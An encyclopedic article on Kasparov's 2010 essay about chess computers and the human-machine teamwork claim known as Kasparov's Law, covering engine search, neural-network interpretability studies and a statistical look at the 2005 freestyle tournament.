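# Kasparov's "The Chess Master and the Computer" and Kasparov's Law

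## The essay and its two claims

"The Chess Master and the Computer" is an essay by Garry Kasparov, the thirteenth world chess champion, on what the rise of unbeatable machines has meant for chess and for the study of intelligence. The New York Review of Books published it in the issue of 11 February 2010. Kasparov's first claim is that chess programs that win by searching millions of moves have taught researchers little about how people think. His second, which readers later named Kasparov's Law, is that a weak player with a computer and a good way of working beats both a strong computer on its own and a strong player who uses a computer badly.

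*The Chess Master and the Computer* is formally a review of *Chess Metaphors: Artificial Intelligence and the Human Mind* by the biologist Diego Rasskin-Gutman, which MIT Press published in Deborah Klosky's translation from the Spanish. Kasparov gives the book a few paragraphs and little praise. In his view, it succeeds at being "an overview of overviews, if little else", and its opening chapter on the brain tempts the reader to skip ahead. He agrees with Rasskin-Gutman that chess makes a good laboratory because results measure skill numerically, but he would rather use it to study human minds than artificial ones.

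### How an engine chose a move

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. The strong engines of Kasparov's day relied on brute-force search, which meant examining huge numbers of possible move sequences and scoring the position at the end of each. The score was mostly a count of material, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop about 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Programmers added fractions of a pawn for positional factors such as a safe king or a rook on an open file.

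Suppose an engine playing White is choosing between two moves and searches one move for each side. If it captures a pawn with a knight, Black can take the knight, which leaves White at 1 − 3 = −2, or overlook it, which leaves White at +1. If it puts a rook on an open file, Black's two replies lead to scores of +0.3 and +0.2. The engine scores each move by the reply that is worst for White, so the capture is worth −2 and the rook move +0.2, and it moves the rook. A deeper search repeats this step, taking the highest score on White's turns and the lowest on Black's, until one best line remains.

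A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so four moves by each side produce some 2.25 trillion sequences. IBM's Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat Kasparov, could assess 200 million positions per second, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What Deep Blue Taught Kasparov*. At that speed, it would have needed about three hours to get through them all. Engines therefore used a shortcut called alpha-beta search. If the engine above has already scored the rook move at +0.2, and the first reply it examines to the knight capture gives −2, it can drop the capture, because examining Black's other replies cannot raise the capture's score. In the best case, this cuts the number of final positions to assess from 2.25 trillion to about 3 million without changing the move chosen.

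In *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, a review of Kasparov's later book, Collins (2017) relates this to a distinction the mathematician Claude Shannon drew in 1949. A Type A program examines every move, level by level, while a Type B program picks out a few promising moves and studies those in depth, which is closer to what people do. Alpha-beta search is Type A, because it skips only lines that cannot affect the answer. Kasparov was disappointed with computer chess largely because Type A programs won out over Type B.

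An engine has to stop its search at some depth, and it misses consequences just past that point, a problem called the horizon effect. If the engine in the example had looked only at its own move, it would have counted an extra pawn and lost a knight. Real engines followed captures further than that, but they made the same error at greater depth and could mistake a sacrifice that paid off ten moves later for free material. They could also play pointless delaying moves that pushed an unavoidable loss past the horizon, where it no longer counted. Strong players learned to exploit this. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, won two games against the program Deep Fritz by playing for long-term advantages beyond its search.

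Elo ratings measure the strength of people and engines alike. With a win counting 1 and a draw ½, a player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400)).

Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After each game the rating moves in proportion to the gap between the actual and the expected result, so a favourite gains little by winning and drops a lot by losing. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, puts today's engines at about 3600. Magnus Carlsen's peak was 2882, and on those figures Carlsen could expect one or two points from a hundred games. (Engines earn their ratings mostly against each other, so the comparison is rough.)

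### From Deep Blue to the formula

In Hamburg in 1985 Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and won every game, though he had to rescue one with a sacrifice that the machine should have declined. In 1996 he beat Deep Blue 4–2. IBM then doubled the machine's processing power and, according to the University of Alberta page *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, hired Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster (the highest title in chess), to work full-time on its chess knowledge. Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch 3½–2½, and IBM shut the project down. In 2003 Kasparov drew two matches against commercial programs, with one win for each side in each match. By 2010, he wrote, a $50 program for a home PC would "crush most grandmasters".

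Kasparov's first claim starts with the AI researchers whom Deep Blue's 1997 victory disappointed. Chess had long been a symbol of intellect. According to an account of Deep Blue's predecessor on the page *Gary K.Kasparov*, a machine that mastered chess would prove to many people either that thinking can be modelled or that chess does not involve thinking. The researchers had hoped for a machine with something like human intuition, but they got one that calculated very fast and was, in Kasparov's phrase, intelligent "the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent".

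At the end of the essay, Kasparov returns to this point and makes it an accusation. The pioneers had wanted a program that thought about chess as people do, and perhaps even learned it that way. Instead, each year brought new engines built on search methods from the 1960s and 1970s, because brute force won games and sold copies. Kasparov blames "incrementalism and the demands of the market". This accusation is separate from the claim that engines reveal little about thought. That claim is a question of evidence, and it could be true even if nobody was wrong to build the engines.

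He has mostly stuck to this view. In a 2026 interview, carried in Greek by Skai.gr as *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, he said that recent AI had confirmed his belief that human and machine intelligence differ in kind. He has wavered on the goal itself. In Mols's *Adding Humanity to Smart Machines*, a Communications of the ACM interview from when *Deep Thinking* was new, he called it futile to reconstruct the biological brain in a machine and judged machine creativity by its results, not by how the machine gets them. These remarks differ greatly from the regret he expressed in 2010, though they don't flatly contradict it, because a program could think like a person without copying a brain.

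The second claim grew out of an experiment. Kasparov reasoned that computers are good at what people are bad at, and vice versa, so the two should play as partners. In León, Spain, in 1998, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in the first match of what he called Advanced Chess, in which each player could consult an engine during the game. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the match with engines ended 3–3. Kasparov argues that the machines removed tactical blunders for both players and so cancelled his advantage in calculation. That is plausible, but six games is a small sample, and both players were short of time to use an unfamiliar tool. Kasparov was harsher in a 2017 TED talk (transcript on the subtitling site Amara), where he said that both players had failed to combine human and machine skills effectively.

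A 2005 freestyle tournament impressed Kasparov more. In this online event, which allowed any kind of help, two American amateurs with three computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. He drew the formula from this result and then turned directly to talent.

Journalists had been asking Kasparov about his gifts since he won the world title at 22, and he thought they were asking the wrong thing. He allows that people differ in memory and in visual and spatial skill, but he also counts as talents the capacity for days of concentrated work and the capacity to keep absorbing new information. He argues that players who study how their own decisions turned out improve in the way a computer does when it gets a smarter algorithm. The hardware stays the same, but, he writes, "we can definitely upgrade our software". The amateurs' victory fit this belief well, since they were not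 the strongest players and did not have the fastest machines. The same belief links his two claims, because he admired the amateurs for finding a better method and faulted the chess programmers for settling for faster hardware.

### Two comparisons in one formula

Kasparov wrote that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". This first claim compares a team with a machine and bears on whether the person adds anything. He found it more remarkable that the same team was also "superior to a strong human + machine + inferior process". Both sides in this second comparison have people and machines, so it bears on whether a good process can make up for weaker chess. By process he means roughly how a team divides the work, questions its machines and settles disagreements between them.

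The first comparison is demanding because a computer can make a person play far better without the pair ever beating the computer. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a survey of chess research, distinguishes improving the person's play from beating the computer. The second, harder result is usually called synergy, which means that a human-machine team does better than the better of its two members alone. Kasparov's wording goes further still, because the team beats a strong machine while using one that may be ordinary.

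Either comparison can fail while the other holds. If engines were so good that any human change to their moves was a mistake, a team could at best equal its own engine, and the first comparison would be false. The second would still hold, because an amateur who played the engine's moves unchanged would beat a grandmaster who kept overruling an engine.

The word "better" is a weak spot in Kasparov's formula. He credits the winners with skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions, but gives no way to judge a process except by who won, so the formula risks being true by definition.

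### How a result became a law

*Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010), a blog post of 22 January, singled out the passage before the issue's cover date. The passage described one tournament in the past tense, but in 2017 Kasparov made the claim general. In his TED talk, which the ICGA Journal reprinted as Kasparov (2017), he said the team "is" superior. Later that year, at the hacker conference DEF CON, he predicted that a weak player with an ordinary machine and a superior process "will be dominant" over a strong player with a strong computer and an inferior process. *Kasparov’s Razor* (2017), a post by the founder of a legal-technology startup, quotes the DEF CON version. The founder had noticed the same pattern in legal work, had never seen a name for it, and proposed "Kasparov’s Razor".

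Kasparov's book *Deep Thinking*, written with Mig Greengard, came out the same year. Its reviewers differ in how much of the formula they repeat. strategy+business' *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer* and Collins give only the comparison between two human-machine teams, while *Book Report*, a product manager's blog post, gives both comparisons in the exact words of the 2010 essay. All three misdate the freestyle tournament. Collins puts it in 1995, strategy+business puts it in the 1990s, and *Book Report* says it grew out of an event in 2007. The date matters because in 1995 no computer had yet won a classical game against a reigning world champion, so a team that outplayed the machines of that time would have proved much less.

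Collins also reports that Kasparov expects engines and hardware to improve until the human partner, in Collins's words, "adds nothing to the mix". Kasparov therefore expects the first comparison to stop holding eventually, at least in chess, a limit that most retellings leave out.

The name was already in use when Mols interviewed Kasparov, who said "Some refer to this as 'Kasparov's Law'" and that he was sure it held "in all fields of human-machine cooperation". He gave only the second comparison there, now calling the winning team "far superior". He illustrated the value of human help with medical scans and online translation, where he thought people would always be needed for the last few per cent. But his only evidence for the law was chess tournaments, which don't show whether it holds in other fields. According to *Book Report*, he would prefer a different name. His own website nevertheless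 carries a War on the Rocks article that uses the name, and the business book *The Humachine* has a section headed "Kasparov's Law: Triumph of Process".

Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues (2022) make the fullest military use of the law in *Weak Human, Strong Force*, applying it to command and control, recruitment and training. They read "weak human" as someone who lacks a grandmaster's expertise but understands the machine's rules, and they want entrance exams to test for that understanding. Their best example is a system that takes over an F-16 to stop it hitting the ground. Early versions pulled up unnecessarily, so many pilots switched the system off and still distrusted it after it had become reliable. The case shows that operators can lose a machine's benefits by switching it off, but it is poor support for the law's first comparison, because pilots do best to leave a proven system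 of this kind on. Phillips-Levine and colleagues accept this for split-second decisions, and ask for close knowledge of the machine's workings mainly in slower work such as intelligence analysis.

Other military writing states the claim more loosely. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) credits Kasparov with noting that "in many instances" lower-ranked players with computers could outperform top grandmasters. This version omits both the role of process and the fact that the grandmasters had computers too. The second omission matters because an amateur who used an engine to beat an unaided grandmaster would show only that the engine is strong.

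## What chess programs have shown about human thought

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by brute-force search, so its victory was no evidence about how people think. Many AI researchers had wrongly assumed that only a machine that thought like a person could beat the champion. If they had been right, the winning program would also have been a working model of human thought, which they could have taken apart and studied.

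This argument restates Kasparov's first claim, and it holds for Deep Blue. His evidence about human thought comes from his own play. In a 1999 game against Topalov, he pictured the winning position fifteen moves ahead, which he calls unusual, but still missed a shorter win. He concludes that people depend much more on judging a few moves correctly than on looking further ahead.

Three questions about chess programs are easy to confuse: whether a program plays well, whether it works as a person does, and whether people can learn from it. On playing strength, Kasparov was plainly right in 2010 that the contest was over. Later research has added more on the other two questions.

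### Fruit flies bred for speed

Kasparov charged that the market had starved every approach but brute force of resources. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had made a similar complaint in *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review published in Science a month after Deep Blue's victory. He recalled that the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the Drosophila, or fruit fly, of AI, meaning a simple subject that could teach researchers about harder ones. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had bred fruit flies for racing. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

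McCarthy was more specific than Kasparov, because he named the human methods that programmers had dropped or never managed to copy. Early programs picked out promising moves, as people do, but sometimes rejected good ones. Around 1969 programmers switched to examining every move, though McCarthy later noted that Deep Blue did skip some moves deep in its search. People also notice that a move that failed in one position will probably fail in a similar one. An early Soviet program did this, but the programs of 1997 spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times.

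People also divide the board into regions and think about each before combining the results, which the programs of 1997 did not do. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32, where he expected people to play almost as well as before but programs to be unable to search deeply. If the wider board allowed four times as many moves per position, there would be about 65,000 (4⁸) times as many possible sequences of four moves by each side.

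His remedy was to hold tournaments with strict limits on computing, such as one second per move on identical machines. He also suggested letting players check their ideas with computers, a year before Kasparov and Topalov did so in León.

McCarthy's account suggests that the market was not solely to blame, because public funders were wary of chess too. In the 1970s a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked that a student's dissertation on a chess program not acknowledge the agency's support. Other approaches did survive on a small scale. McCarthy credits the computer scientist Barbara Liskov with showing that, for certain endgames, chess books teach something closer to a way of telling whether one position improves on another than a full procedure for winning. This finding about human reasoning came out of computer chess, so Kasparov's claim fits the champion programs better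 than the whole field.

### The pawn sacrifice of 1996

Kasparov had once written about Deep Blue in a very different tone. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* (1996), which Time ran after his first match with the machine, he described a pawn sacrifice that Deep Blue made in the first game. It broke up Kasparov's pawns and opened the board, but Deep Blue had no obvious way to win the pawn back. He wrote that he might have played the move himself, and that he "could smell" a new kind of intelligence across the table.

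The two essays conflict less than this suggests, because in both Kasparov holds that the machine reached its moves by inhuman means. Later in the Time piece, he explains that Deep Blue had not really sacrificed a pawn, since it had calculated all the way to winning it back six moves later. But he became less willing to call the result intelligence. In 1996 he left that question open and credited Deep Blue with "a weird kind, an inefficient, inflexible kind", while in 2010 he compared it to an alarm clock. He had lost the rematch in between, and others also played down the machine's intelligence afterwards. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted telling his AI students that such a win was many years off, and noticed how many people were now rushing to deny that the machine was intelligent.

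Kasparov, then the best player in the world, mistook a computer's calculation for intuition, which shows that a single move reveals little about how it was chosen. Researchers who want to know how a program works have to examine its internals.

### AlphaZero's smaller search

DeepMind's program AlphaZero broke with the methods Kasparov had complained about. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of chess but no human games or strategy (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). Its main component is a neural network, a very large formula whose numbers are adjusted during training. For any position, the network produces a probability p for each legal move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

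To choose a move, the program tries out many lines from the current position. At each step it favours moves that have a high p, that have led to good forecasts and that it has not yet tried often. Each move ends up with a share of the tries, π, which is usually a better guide than p because it reflects the search. AlphaZero plays whole games against itself in this way. When a game ends with result z, training adjusts the network to reduce

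(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. If the network forecast +0.2 for a side that went on to win, the squared term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and it falls to zero as the forecast approaches 1. The sum over moves pushes p towards π. The improved network then guides a better search, which supplies better targets for the next round.

AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, after four hours of training. The fully trained version won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72, a lead of about 100 Elo points. It searched 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues call this "arguably a more 'human-like' approach", because the network directs the search to promising lines, as Shannon had proposed. This restored the selectiveness that McCarthy had found lacking in earlier programs. But with a minute for each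 move, AlphaZero still examined nearly 5 million positions, and DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors just to generate its training games.

Kasparov responded in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, an editorial in Science in December 2018. He still held that machines "don't generate chess moves like humans do", but he no longer complained of stagnation. He credited AlphaZero with "superior understanding" and was pleased that its open, aggressive style resembled his own. He also suggested that its style "reflects the truth" because the program had taught itself. That goes too far, since self-play finds what works for one network and one kind of search. But AlphaZero did disprove his gloomiest fear in the 2010 essay, that nobody would bother with anything but brute force.

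### Human ideas inside the networks

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including Kramnik, searched the program's network for human chess concepts. They used probes, which are simple formulas for reading a concept from the numbers inside a network. One such concept was whether a player could capture the enemy queen. If a probe succeeds on new positions, the network must carry that information in an accessible form, though it may not use it. Many concepts became readable after about 32,000 training steps, although AlphaZero had not been trained on any human games. But its choice of openings did not develop the way human players' choices did over history.

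In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network uses information about later moves to choose its current one. They ran the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, without any search on 22,500 hard puzzles that it could solve. For one square at a time, they replaced the network's stored numbers with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this to the square where the player's second move would land had an effect large enough to cut the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most damaging of the unrelated squares would typically have cut it only to about 37%. A probe could also identify the second move with 92% accuracy. The network had therefore learned to look ahead, at least in difficult positions.

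In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that Leela's network could process information up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines at once. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that tendencies from training can override the look-ahead.

In 2025, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues drew a more negative conclusion in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied another network, which plays at grandmaster strength, also without search. Their probes detected six human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but mostly with 50–65% accuracy by layer 15 of 18. They infer that the network's thinking becomes increasingly "alien" in deeper layers. The late layers may instead have already turned the concepts into a choice of move, and no longer need to keep them in a form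 that probes can read. Either way, these networks share more with human players than Deep Blue did, but nobody has shown that they choose moves by the same steps as a person.

### Programs trained on human games

The Maia programs come closer to the goal Kasparov regretted seeing abandoned, since their makers train them to play as people do, including making mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the original Maia, which could imitate players at a chosen skill level. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained the latest version, Maia-3, on fast games from the site Lichess. The network receives the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings, and predicts the next move without searching ahead.

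On 884,049 test positions, Maia-3's top choice matched the human move 57.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. The test excluded each game's first ten moves and moves made in severe time trouble. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on imitating individual players, calls Maia-3 the most accurate human move predictor so far. No program could reach 100%, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. Accuracy rose substantially when the network received earlier positions as well as the current one. Monroe and colleagues had expected this because people follow plans, though recent moves may also help by showing which part of the board is active.

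Predicting human moves well does not make Maia a model of human thinking. Monroe and colleagues used Maia-3's network design to make Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger, so Maia-3's human style comes mainly from the games it trained on. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found most of the human biases it tested for in an earlier Maia's moves, but not people's reluctance to move pieces backwards.

The best evidence on how Maia produces its mistakes comes from *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). Maia-2 takes a rating as an input, so Jiao and colleagues could test the same network on the same position at different ratings. They chose positions where it blundered at low ratings and found the best move at high ratings. Probes for 172 chess concepts averaged about 96% accuracy, and this barely changed with the rating, which suggests that the network does not imitate weak players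 by losing knowledge. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the network's final layer, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

Maia-2 therefore blunders even though it has the information needed to avoid the blunder. A beginner who makes the same mistake may not have noticed the threat. People also fail to use things they know, so the result doesn't prove that Maia-2 errs in an inhuman way, but it does show that a program can make a human-looking mistake without lacking the information a beginner might have missed.

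### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can learn from a program that works nothing like them. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that training with engines had made players less dogmatic and more willing to judge a move by whether it worked. These players learned from the engines' moves and scores. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves and teach those.

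They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. If z⁺ stands for the network's internal numbers along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one, they looked for a list of weights w, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

w · z⁺ ≥ w · z⁻

at every step. Such a w picks out something that the chosen line has more of, and Schut and colleagues treat it as a candidate concept. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.) They kept a candidate only if examples of it helped a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero to improve, which eliminated 97.6% of candidates. They then dropped those that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

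Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's answers and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because there were only four players and the later puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves, which a comparison group that practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to rule out. The scores also measured only how often the players chose AlphaZero's move.

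In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose a natural developing bishop move. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on the concept behind this one before the teaching, and two of four after it. The method gives no explanation in words, so the players had to work out the idea from the examples. Schut and colleagues could themselves describe it only loosely.

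## The 2005 tournament behind the law

Kasparov's Advanced Chess match with Topalov at León in June 1998 was tied, with two wins each and two draws. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, each player had 60 minutes per game and could consult a database of past games only in the third and fourth games. Kasparov then won a five-minute play-off without computers. This is consistent with the engines having cancelled his advantage in the match, though one very fast game proves little. In the newspaper column *Chess*, Polhill (1998) described the play-off as the only decent game of the event and called the rest "utterly futile".

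In 1999 the Indian grandmaster Viswanathan Anand beat the former world champion Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the same format. The Independent's columnist had never seen anyone else operate chess software nearly as fast as Anand. Anand was also the stronger player by then, so the result doesn't show how much his speed helped. León dropped Advanced Chess after five years, during which it won "a few fans and many critics", according to ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov*.

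Freestyle chess removed the remaining restrictions. In 2004, Althofer and Klaustermeyer's *Freestyle Blitz Tournament August 7* invited people, computers and any mixture of them to a fast online event. The tournament that impressed Kasparov, the PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament, followed in 2005 on Playchess, a server run by the chess-software company ChessBase. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored it.

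The tournament had three stages. ChessBase reported that 48 entrants played a seven-round qualifier in late May. The best of them joined grandmasters, other titled players and invited computer teams in the main tournament, where 43 entrants started and played up to eight games each. The top eight went on to knockout matches of four games. In the last two stages, each side had 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. That gave each side 70 minutes for a 40-move game, or less than two minutes to consult its machines and choose each move. First prize was $10,000.

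### Two amateurs and three PCs

The winners entered as "ZackS" and stayed anonymous until the end, because they wanted opponents to take them seriously. They were Steven Cramton, 28, who coached football and a small chess team, and Zackary Stephen, 24, a database administrator with a master's degree in statistics. Both lived in New Hampshire. Cramton had a US rating of 1685. Stephen's was 1381 according to their own account, ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), and 1398 according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). In the semi-final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, rated 2542. Without computers, Cramton could have expected less than one point from a hundred games against him. (US and international ratings come from separate pools, so this is a rough figure.)

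They used three ordinary PCs, one of them borrowed from Cramton's father. Their main engines were Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, although several teams in the qualifier already had Shredder 9. They began each decision by listing candidate moves, usually three or fewer, drawn from their own experience of similar positions or from moves the engines agreed on. Each man then explored different lines. When one found a strong continuation, they examined it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They also knew how each engine tended to evaluate particular kinds of position, which would have helped them decide which one to trust when the engines disagreed. They believed they could see past the horizon effect, which they considered the main weakness of most engines.

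The method sometimes failed, especially in complicated positions. In the quarter-final they faced Rentner2, the playing name of the international master Jörg Blauert, who also had a computer. In the second game they spent a long time on a possible knight sacrifice without reaching a conclusion, then chose another line and soon thought their position was probably lost. In the third they had Blauert in trouble and short of time, but "after a little arguing" they missed the best continuation and he equalised. They won the match in the fourth game.

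### The decisive game of the final

In the final, ZackS met the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who worked with a colleague rated above 2600 and with computers. The first two games were draws. Dobrov surprised the Americans in the first game with an opening he rarely played, so for the third they switched to a different line against it, which Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games.

On move 7 Stephen normally castled. This time he and Cramton retreated a bishop, because they expected Dobrov to answer this more common move quickly with a pawn advance that Stephen had analysed in depth. Dobrov did so. On move 16 they played a pawn thrust that Stephen had found in a correspondence game months earlier. Because each move added 15 seconds, they now had two minutes more on their clock than at the start, while Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes. Two moves later they could not find a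 good plan for Dobrov.

Kasparov's idea of coaching the machines fits move 23 better. Nearly every engine wanted 23.h3, a one-square pawn move. After some thought, the Americans played 23.Qe3, bringing the queen back to the e3 square, so that Dobrov would have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. He moved his queen, and they then played h3. They had accepted the engines' move but changed its timing. They did something similar against Blauert, as ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) describes. Spectators with engines expected a rook move on move 30, but ZackS prepared it first and played it on move 33, when it was much stronger. (One of their own engines may have suggested the delay after a longer search.)

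It is hard to say how much 23.Qe3 contributed to the win. Fritz 8 rated Black's position slightly better several moves later, and Stephen says the win became forced only with Dobrov's 34th move. But the preparation had already given the Americans extra time and a position their opponents found difficult. ZackS drew the fourth game and won the match 2½–1½.

### How weak the "weak" humans were

ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that when Stephen was asked about his chess credentials during the event, he said his main qualification was having played more than 10,000 engine games on Playchess. He had also played a few thousand fast games himself. His rating measured how well he played chess alone, which the tournament didn't test. He may have been among the most experienced people in the field at choosing between engines and preparing openings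 with them.

In *Freestyle*, a look back at seven such tournaments, the correspondence grandmaster Nickel (2008) credits every winner, including ZackS, with strong hardware, good opening books and advanced knowledge of engines. He adds that most chess professionals avoided the effort of acquiring that knowledge. If so, the final was partly a contest between amateurs who specialized in using engines and opponents who were new to it. Kasparov's phrase "weak human" accurately describes the amateurs' chess ratings, but it can mislead readers into thinking any casual player with a good routine could have done the same.

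The ratings also matter only if the two men chose the moves themselves. Many spectators suspected that a grandmaster had helped them, and some suspected Kasparov. He denied it and joked that even help from the devil would probably have been within the rules. Cramton and Stephen said that nobody, titled or not, had helped them. ChessBase found no evidence against this, but nobody could supervise anonymous teams playing from home.

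### Hydra and the rest of the field

The favourite was Hydra, a purpose-built chess computer belonging to the PAL Group. Its team entered two versions. Zor_Champ had 16 processors and played alone, while Ares01 had 32 processors and a human who could intervene. The team had installed Ares01 two days before the event and had not fully tested it. Neither version reached the last eight.

| Entry | People | Machines | Qualifier, of 7 | Main tournament, of 8 |
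|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZackS | Two amateurs | Three PCs | 6 | 6½ |
| V_Dobrov | Grandmaster, with a colleague in the final | Not published | – | 5½ |
| Dieb Fritz | None during play | Four-processor server | 5 | 5 |
| Ares01 | Some intervention | Hydra, 32 processors | – | 4 |
| Zor_Champ | None during play | Hydra, 16 processors | – | 3½ |
| Dr.Ex | Player rated almost 2300 | Two PCs | 4½ | 3½ |

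Days after the final, Hydra beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½, although Adams had prepared poorly and had hardly rested since his previous events, according to Chesslodge (2005). Hydra used 64 computers for that match, so the result overstates the strength of the version that had played alone. Ordinary PCs were also strong by then. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) reports that in Bilbao in October 2004, Fritz on a laptop scored 3½ out of 4 against top grandmasters, the same as Hydra. Hydra's special hardware may therefore have given it a smaller advantage over ZackS's PCs than its reputation suggested.

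### Kasparov's account against the record

Most of Kasparov's paragraph on the tournament is accurate. The prize money was substantial, grandmasters did enter with computers and colleagues, and he describes the winners correctly. ChessBase's reports neither confirm nor contradict his claim that the grandmasters each used several computers at once.

He also wrote that teams of people and machines "dominated even the strongest computers". The results mostly support this, since six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. But Dieb Fritz, a server running commercial engines without human intervention, also reached the quarter-finals and outscored more than thirty other entrants in the main tournament.

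Kasparov's next claim, that Hydra "was no match for a strong human player using a relatively weak laptop", is doubtful. Hydra may have lost such a game, because Zor_Champ dropped 4½ points, but ChessBase's reports do not describe one. The closest example is the quarter-final in which Kosyrev, with a lesser machine, outclassed Dieb Fritz. In one game Dieb Fritz locked its own pawns on dark squares, where they blocked its bishop, and Kosyrev traded pieces until this weakness decided the endgame. ChessBase's commentator wondered whether Kosyrev had foreseen this on move 17 and thought only a human could have. But Kosyrev offered a draw on the next move, which suggests he did not yet see a clear win.

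Clive Thompson later wrote that Cramton and Stephen beat Hydra (*Smarter Than You Think*, extracted in ChessBase's *How technology is changing our minds*, 2013). They did finish far ahead of it, but the 2005 reports mention no game between them.

Kasparov attributes the victory to the amateurs' skill at coaching their machines. This is an interpretation, and it holds only if the result was more than luck.

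### Could it have been luck?

Suppose two sides are equally strong and draw half their games, so that each wins a quarter. Each game then works like two tosses of a fair coin, with one side scoring half a point for each head. Two heads are a win for that side, one head is a draw, and no heads is a loss.

A four-game match is eight tosses, two per game, and a side wins outright with at least five heads. That happens in 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 93 of the 256 possible sequences, so ZackS would have had a 36% chance of winning the final outright even if they had been no better than Dobrov's team. If tie-breaks are also even, an average team would win three knockout matches in a row one time in eight.

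The earlier stages are much stronger evidence. ZackS scored 6 out of 7 and then 6½ out of 8, which makes 12½ from 15 games. That requires at least 25 heads in 30 tosses, and the chance is

174,437 / 1,073,741,824,

or about one in 6,000. Because ZackS attracted attention only by winning, the fairer question is how often any of the 48 entrants in the qualifier would manage such a run. If all were equal, the answer is still less than 1%. The assumption about draws does matter. With no draws at all, a single team would score this well about once in 270 tries. But three of the four games in the final were draws, as were all four regular games in the match for third place, so half is a reasonable guess.

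ZackS's score of 83% corresponds to a lead of about 280 Elo points over its average opponent. But the average opponent was not a grandmaster. Some entrants in the qualifier simply left an engine running, and one team played two games without its engine because it had chosen the wrong setting.

The same arithmetic shows weaker support for each half of Kasparov's Law. In eight games between equal sides, a score typically varies by about one point either way, and the gap between two such scores by about 1.4 points. ZackS finished one point ahead of Dobrov's team in both the main tournament and the final. Both results favour the amateurs, but neither would be surprising between equal teams.

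For the first comparison, Hydra's failure is weaker evidence than it looks. An average entrant would score 3½ or less from eight games 40% of the time, while a machine good enough to expect 6 points would do so less than 1% of the time. Zor_Champ was therefore probably not much stronger than the field, but it may not have been weaker either.

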